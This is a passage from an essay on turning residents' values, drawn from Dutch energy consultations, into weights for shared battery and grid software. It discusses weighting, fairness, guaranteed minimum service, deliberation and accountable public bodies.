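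In a value profile, the five values and the starting matrix already reflect whoever wrote the most motivations, and reweighting the finished matrices would not change either. To produce a representative profile, a scheme has to weight the motivations from the beginning or recruit a balanced sample before drawing up the list of values.

What people were asked also matters, and no weighting can change that. Fairness is not one of the five values in the matrix, which covers only people's reasons for supporting options, and people did not see any of the six options as clearly fairer than the rest. Fairness was much more prominent when the consultation asked about worries. Of the people who described a worry, 14 per cent mentioned an unfair distribution of benefits and burdens.

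Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest correcting for the absence of poorer voters by choosing a higher p, which gives distant answers more influence on the profile. This only works if the poorer people who do vote give unusual answers. A higher p gives just as much extra influence to a rich voter with unusual views, and none to people who didn't vote. Abia Alonso and colleagues also describe combining the votes with a separate estimate of what the whole population values, which is more promising because it brings in new information. A Dutch national consultation in 2023 did something similar at the recruitment stage. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat had 3,197 participants from a group selected to match the adult population by age, gender and type of education, and another 4,699 who chose to take part. An operator can compare two such groups to find out how much the volunteers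 differ.

### Counting some people more than others

Reweighting aims to give everyone in the population the same influence. But some people have much more at stake, and arguably they should count for more.

Suppose the villagers number only 20. With equal weights, the mean weight on the landscape is 0.45 and the scheme builds the turbine. If each villager counts double, because they will hear the blades at night and the street's residents will not, the mean is 0.51 and the scheme doesn't build it. Equal weights are easy to check and hard to manipulate. But they count a mild preference about a distant view as much as a concern about noise in one's own bedroom, and the villagers' influence shrinks as more people who live far from the turbine are included.

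Weights for need have a more serious problem, which shows up with medical equipment. Take the thirty homes and count only cost and security, using Anna's ratings. The software then keeps the 60 per cent reserve if the mean weight on security is above 0.45. Two households depend on medical equipment and give security 0.9, while the other 28 give it 0.3:

| | Mean weight on security | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
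| Everyone counts equally | 0.34 | 20% |
| The two households count five times | 0.46 | 60% |
| The same, after the other 28 lower their weight to 0.25 | 0.42 | 20% |

Counting the two households five times protects them only until their neighbours become slightly more worried about their bills. Raising the factor again would still leave them dependent on the other 28 households not changing their minds. If the scheme applied the extra weight to every value, the two households' opinion of the view would also count five times, even though it has nothing to do with their equipment.

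An operator can instead set energy aside for them. Two homes that need 400 watts each for eight hours use 6.4 kilowatt-hours, or 3.2 per cent of the battery. If switches can separate the homes and the total reserve stays at 20 per cent, the other 28 homes get three hours of backup instead of three hours and twenty minutes. Without switches, the operator would have to reserve 96 kilowatt-hours for the whole street, and a small battery in each of the two homes would probably be cheaper.

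Abia Alonso and colleagues discuss the similar case of replacing stairs with ramps. Ramps get little support in a vote because they help few people, but they help those people a great deal. Abia Alonso and colleagues are right that the small number of supporters shouldn't settle the matter. But the rule they recommend, p = infinity, favours unusual answers. An operator can also find out who can't climb stairs without measuring anyone's values.

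### From what people value to what the system ought to do

Suppose everyone with a claim to be counted answers honestly, and their mean weight on security is 0.4. That is a fact about what people value. To conclude that security ought to have a weight of 0.4 in the software, the operator must also assume that the software ought to follow the average values of the people counted. A survey cannot establish this assumption, because asking residents whether they accept it would only produce another fact about what they think.

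The assumption therefore needs an argument, and Seth Baum discusses several. Some designers may prefer to leave ethics to society, but he replies that they can't, because they still choose who counts and how, and those choices can decide the outcome. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) make a similar point in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They argue that combining people's views moves moral judgement elsewhere, often where it is harder to notice, rather than replacing it.

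Another argument is that many people together judge better than one. This is somewhat convincing for factual questions, such as how often the power fails. But as Seth Baum points out, calling one judgment about values better than another requires a standard that doesn't come from the count, and anyone who has such a standard could give it to the software directly.

The most persuasive argument is about fairness. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel observes that people hold, and will continue to hold, different but reasonable views of what is good. Even a designer who had found the correct moral theory would be imposing it on people who reasonably reject it. Gabriel concludes that designers should look for principles that people can accept as fair despite their disagreements. He follows John Rawls, who asked which principles people would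 choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society.

Rawls's test can help decide how a street should share limited power. Suppose thirty households want 2 kilowatts each, the cable can carry 45 in total, and the 25 owners vote to cut off the five tenants first. The tenants get nothing and the owners get 90 per cent of what they want, whereas equal cuts would give everyone 75 per cent. Someone who did not know which home was theirs would have a one in six chance of getting nothing and a five in six chance of getting 90 per cent. That averages 75 per cent, the same share that equal cuts guarantee. Since losing the fridge and the lights is worse than losing the last few hundred watts, they would choose equal cuts.

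The argument from fairness therefore gives only limited support to adding up people's views. Gabriel treats this as only one candidate for a fair procedure, alongside the veil of ignorance and ideas that most people already share, such as human rights. In the example, a fair procedure rejects the owners' proposal even though an accurate count gives it 83 per cent support.

### Unjust, uninformed and adapted values

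The main objection to following a count is that widely held values may be unjust, and measuring them more accurately does not make them less so. They may also rest on mistakes. For example, a resident who has never been through a long power cut may rate security low because he doesn't know that his heating needs electricity.

People also adapt their preferences to what they have. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, cites Amartya Sen's point that preferences shaped by hardship may not reflect what people would want in better circumstances. A tenant who has heated only one room for years may give warmth a low weight. If the software uses that weight, it will keep her home cold and record the result as consistent with her values.

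A defender of counting can reply that somebody has to decide which values are unjust or mistaken, and that engineers and officials have prejudices too. An operator who corrects residents' answers whenever they seem wrong is no longer consulting them. This is a good reason not to edit the answers but a weaker reason to act on all of them, because a community can publicly set a few protections beforehand without changing anyone's answers. Rawls himself held that majorities may not override basic liberties.

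As Li explains, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that most methods of aligning AI treat people's preferences as a sufficient guide to their values. The paper objects that preferences can be fleeting or superficial, and that a choice leaves out the reasons for it. It argues that a system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. In Li's hospital example, nurses may emphasise the patient as a whole and physicians may emphasise accurate diagnosis, while both work under the same principles of medical ethics. Averaging their preferences would blur the difference between the roles and might leave out the principles.

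Value matrices avoid part of this criticism, since researchers built the Dutch ones partly from people's written reasons. But much of a reason's meaning is lost when it is recorded as a 1 in a table. "Somebody has to take charge" might be about speed, expertise or distrust of the neighbours. A battery is closer than a general chatbot to the narrow, purpose-built tool that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, so the residents who use it have a better chance of agreeing on what it is for. They could agree, for instance, that it should never put anyone's health at risk to earn money. They would still need some measure of their preferences to choose between a 20 and a 30 per cent reserve, because no standard for running a battery settles that.

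Spruit and Mouter stress that the consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân was not a vote, and that its six options were ways of getting people to respond rather than concrete plans. Participants in the later consultations did not want to decide alone either. In the five that asked, only 22 to 30 per cent wanted the government to put residents' input first, while 42 to 58 per cent wanted it to give priority to residents and experts together.

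### Rights and a minimum service

One way to limit what a count can do is to fix some protections before it begins. Unlike a weight, a protection can't be overridden by any change in the neighbours' values, because the software removes every action that would break it before choosing the highest-scoring action among those that remain.

Suppose every home on the street is guaranteed 400 watts, whatever the vote. If the owners' proposal passes, the five tenants get 20 per cent of what they want and the owners get 86 per cent. The tenants can keep their lights and fridges on, but the proposal is still unfair. Blocking it also requires a right to equal treatment, which forbids the software from using ownership as a reason to cut someone's power.

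Guarantees have to be few, and together they must stay within what the cable can supply. If every home were promised 1.6 kilowatts, the street would need 48 and the cable carries 45, so the software would have to break some of the promises, and someone would have to decide which. Guarantees for medical equipment also require proof of need, and some people will not want to tell a battery operator about their health. Somebody also has to write the list of guarantees, and in Súdwest-Fryslân nobody wrote one in advance. Burgerforum gemeente Súdwest-Fryslân's *De energietransitie als ‘samenbeschikking’ van gemeente en Mienskip* (2021), the advice of a citizens' forum, notes that the consultation began without restrictive conditions, apart from a request to bear the regional energy strategy in mind. Starting that way was reasonable for a conversation about policy, but it would be risky for software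 that can switch off people's power.

### Deliberation before counting

Discussion before the count can change what people think. If the owners talked to the tenants, they might learn that electricity is the flats' only source of heat. Abia Alonso and colleagues add that deliberation can lead people to agree on what a value means even if they still disagree about its importance, which makes the later averages easier to interpret.

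It can also change the options. In Súdwest-Fryslân, residents at a workshop added storage to the list of options before the consultation. Afterwards, a forum of 15 residents was to turn the results into advice for the council. A national residents' council, the Inwonerraad Energie, brought together people from across the country to discuss the future energy system and draw up recommendations (Perlaviciute, Gorter and Görsch, 2023).

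But a group of 15 can't statistically represent 90,000 people, and discussion may push members to conform or to take more extreme positions. The Delphi method, which uses several rounds of anonymous questionnaires, reduces this social pressure. Li also warns that well-resourced people may dominate and that those without the time or ability to take part may lose out further. Even after careful deliberation, the 25 owners may still vote to cut off the five tenants.

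The discussion and the count may also fail to inform each other. The province of Gelderland planned for a citizens' assembly to use the results of its PVE, but the assembly hardly did. A policymaker told de Vries and colleagues that it would still be a success if 150 satisfied people told others what they had done. That may be worthwhile, but it is of little use to anyone setting the weights in software.

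### A rule chosen by a public body

A community can also let an accountable body choose the rule. In the Súdwest-Fryslân procedure described by VNG (2021), the association of Dutch municipalities, the elected council made the final decision. A council can reject the proposal to cut off the tenants, even if 83 per cent of the street supports it, and has to defend its reasons in public. Voters can later remove council members, which they can't do with a battery company's software engineers.

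Public bodies, however, have their own interests in a count. In the small municipality of Eemnes, an alderman told the regional media that the PVE confirmed his party's view that residents did not want wind turbines. De Vries and colleagues note that the report nowhere concluded this so bluntly. In Wijk bij Duurstede, several councillors found less support for their views than they had expected, then questioned the fairness of the process and the accuracy of the analysis. Both problems would be smaller if, before anyone saw the numbers, the council had to settle who counts, how to weight the answers and what the result would decide. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum likewise argues that people will have reasons to manipulate a society's combined values if AI follows them, and that preventing this takes governance as well as ethics.

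The choice of body again raises the question of whose values should count. A municipal council answers to the residents of the street but not to those of a village across the boundary, while a province answers to both but knows less about either. Higher levels of government may also have already settled the important questions, a common complaint among participants in the local consultations. Some also felt that the survey was steering them towards wind turbines.

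A shared battery may have no elected body overseeing it. The nearest equivalent is a residents' association that can dismiss the operator and change the rule at an annual meeting. Tenants need a vote in the association, whoever holds the account. The villagers beside the turbine would not be members, so they need to be able to complain to a body that can overrule the association, such as a regulator or a court.
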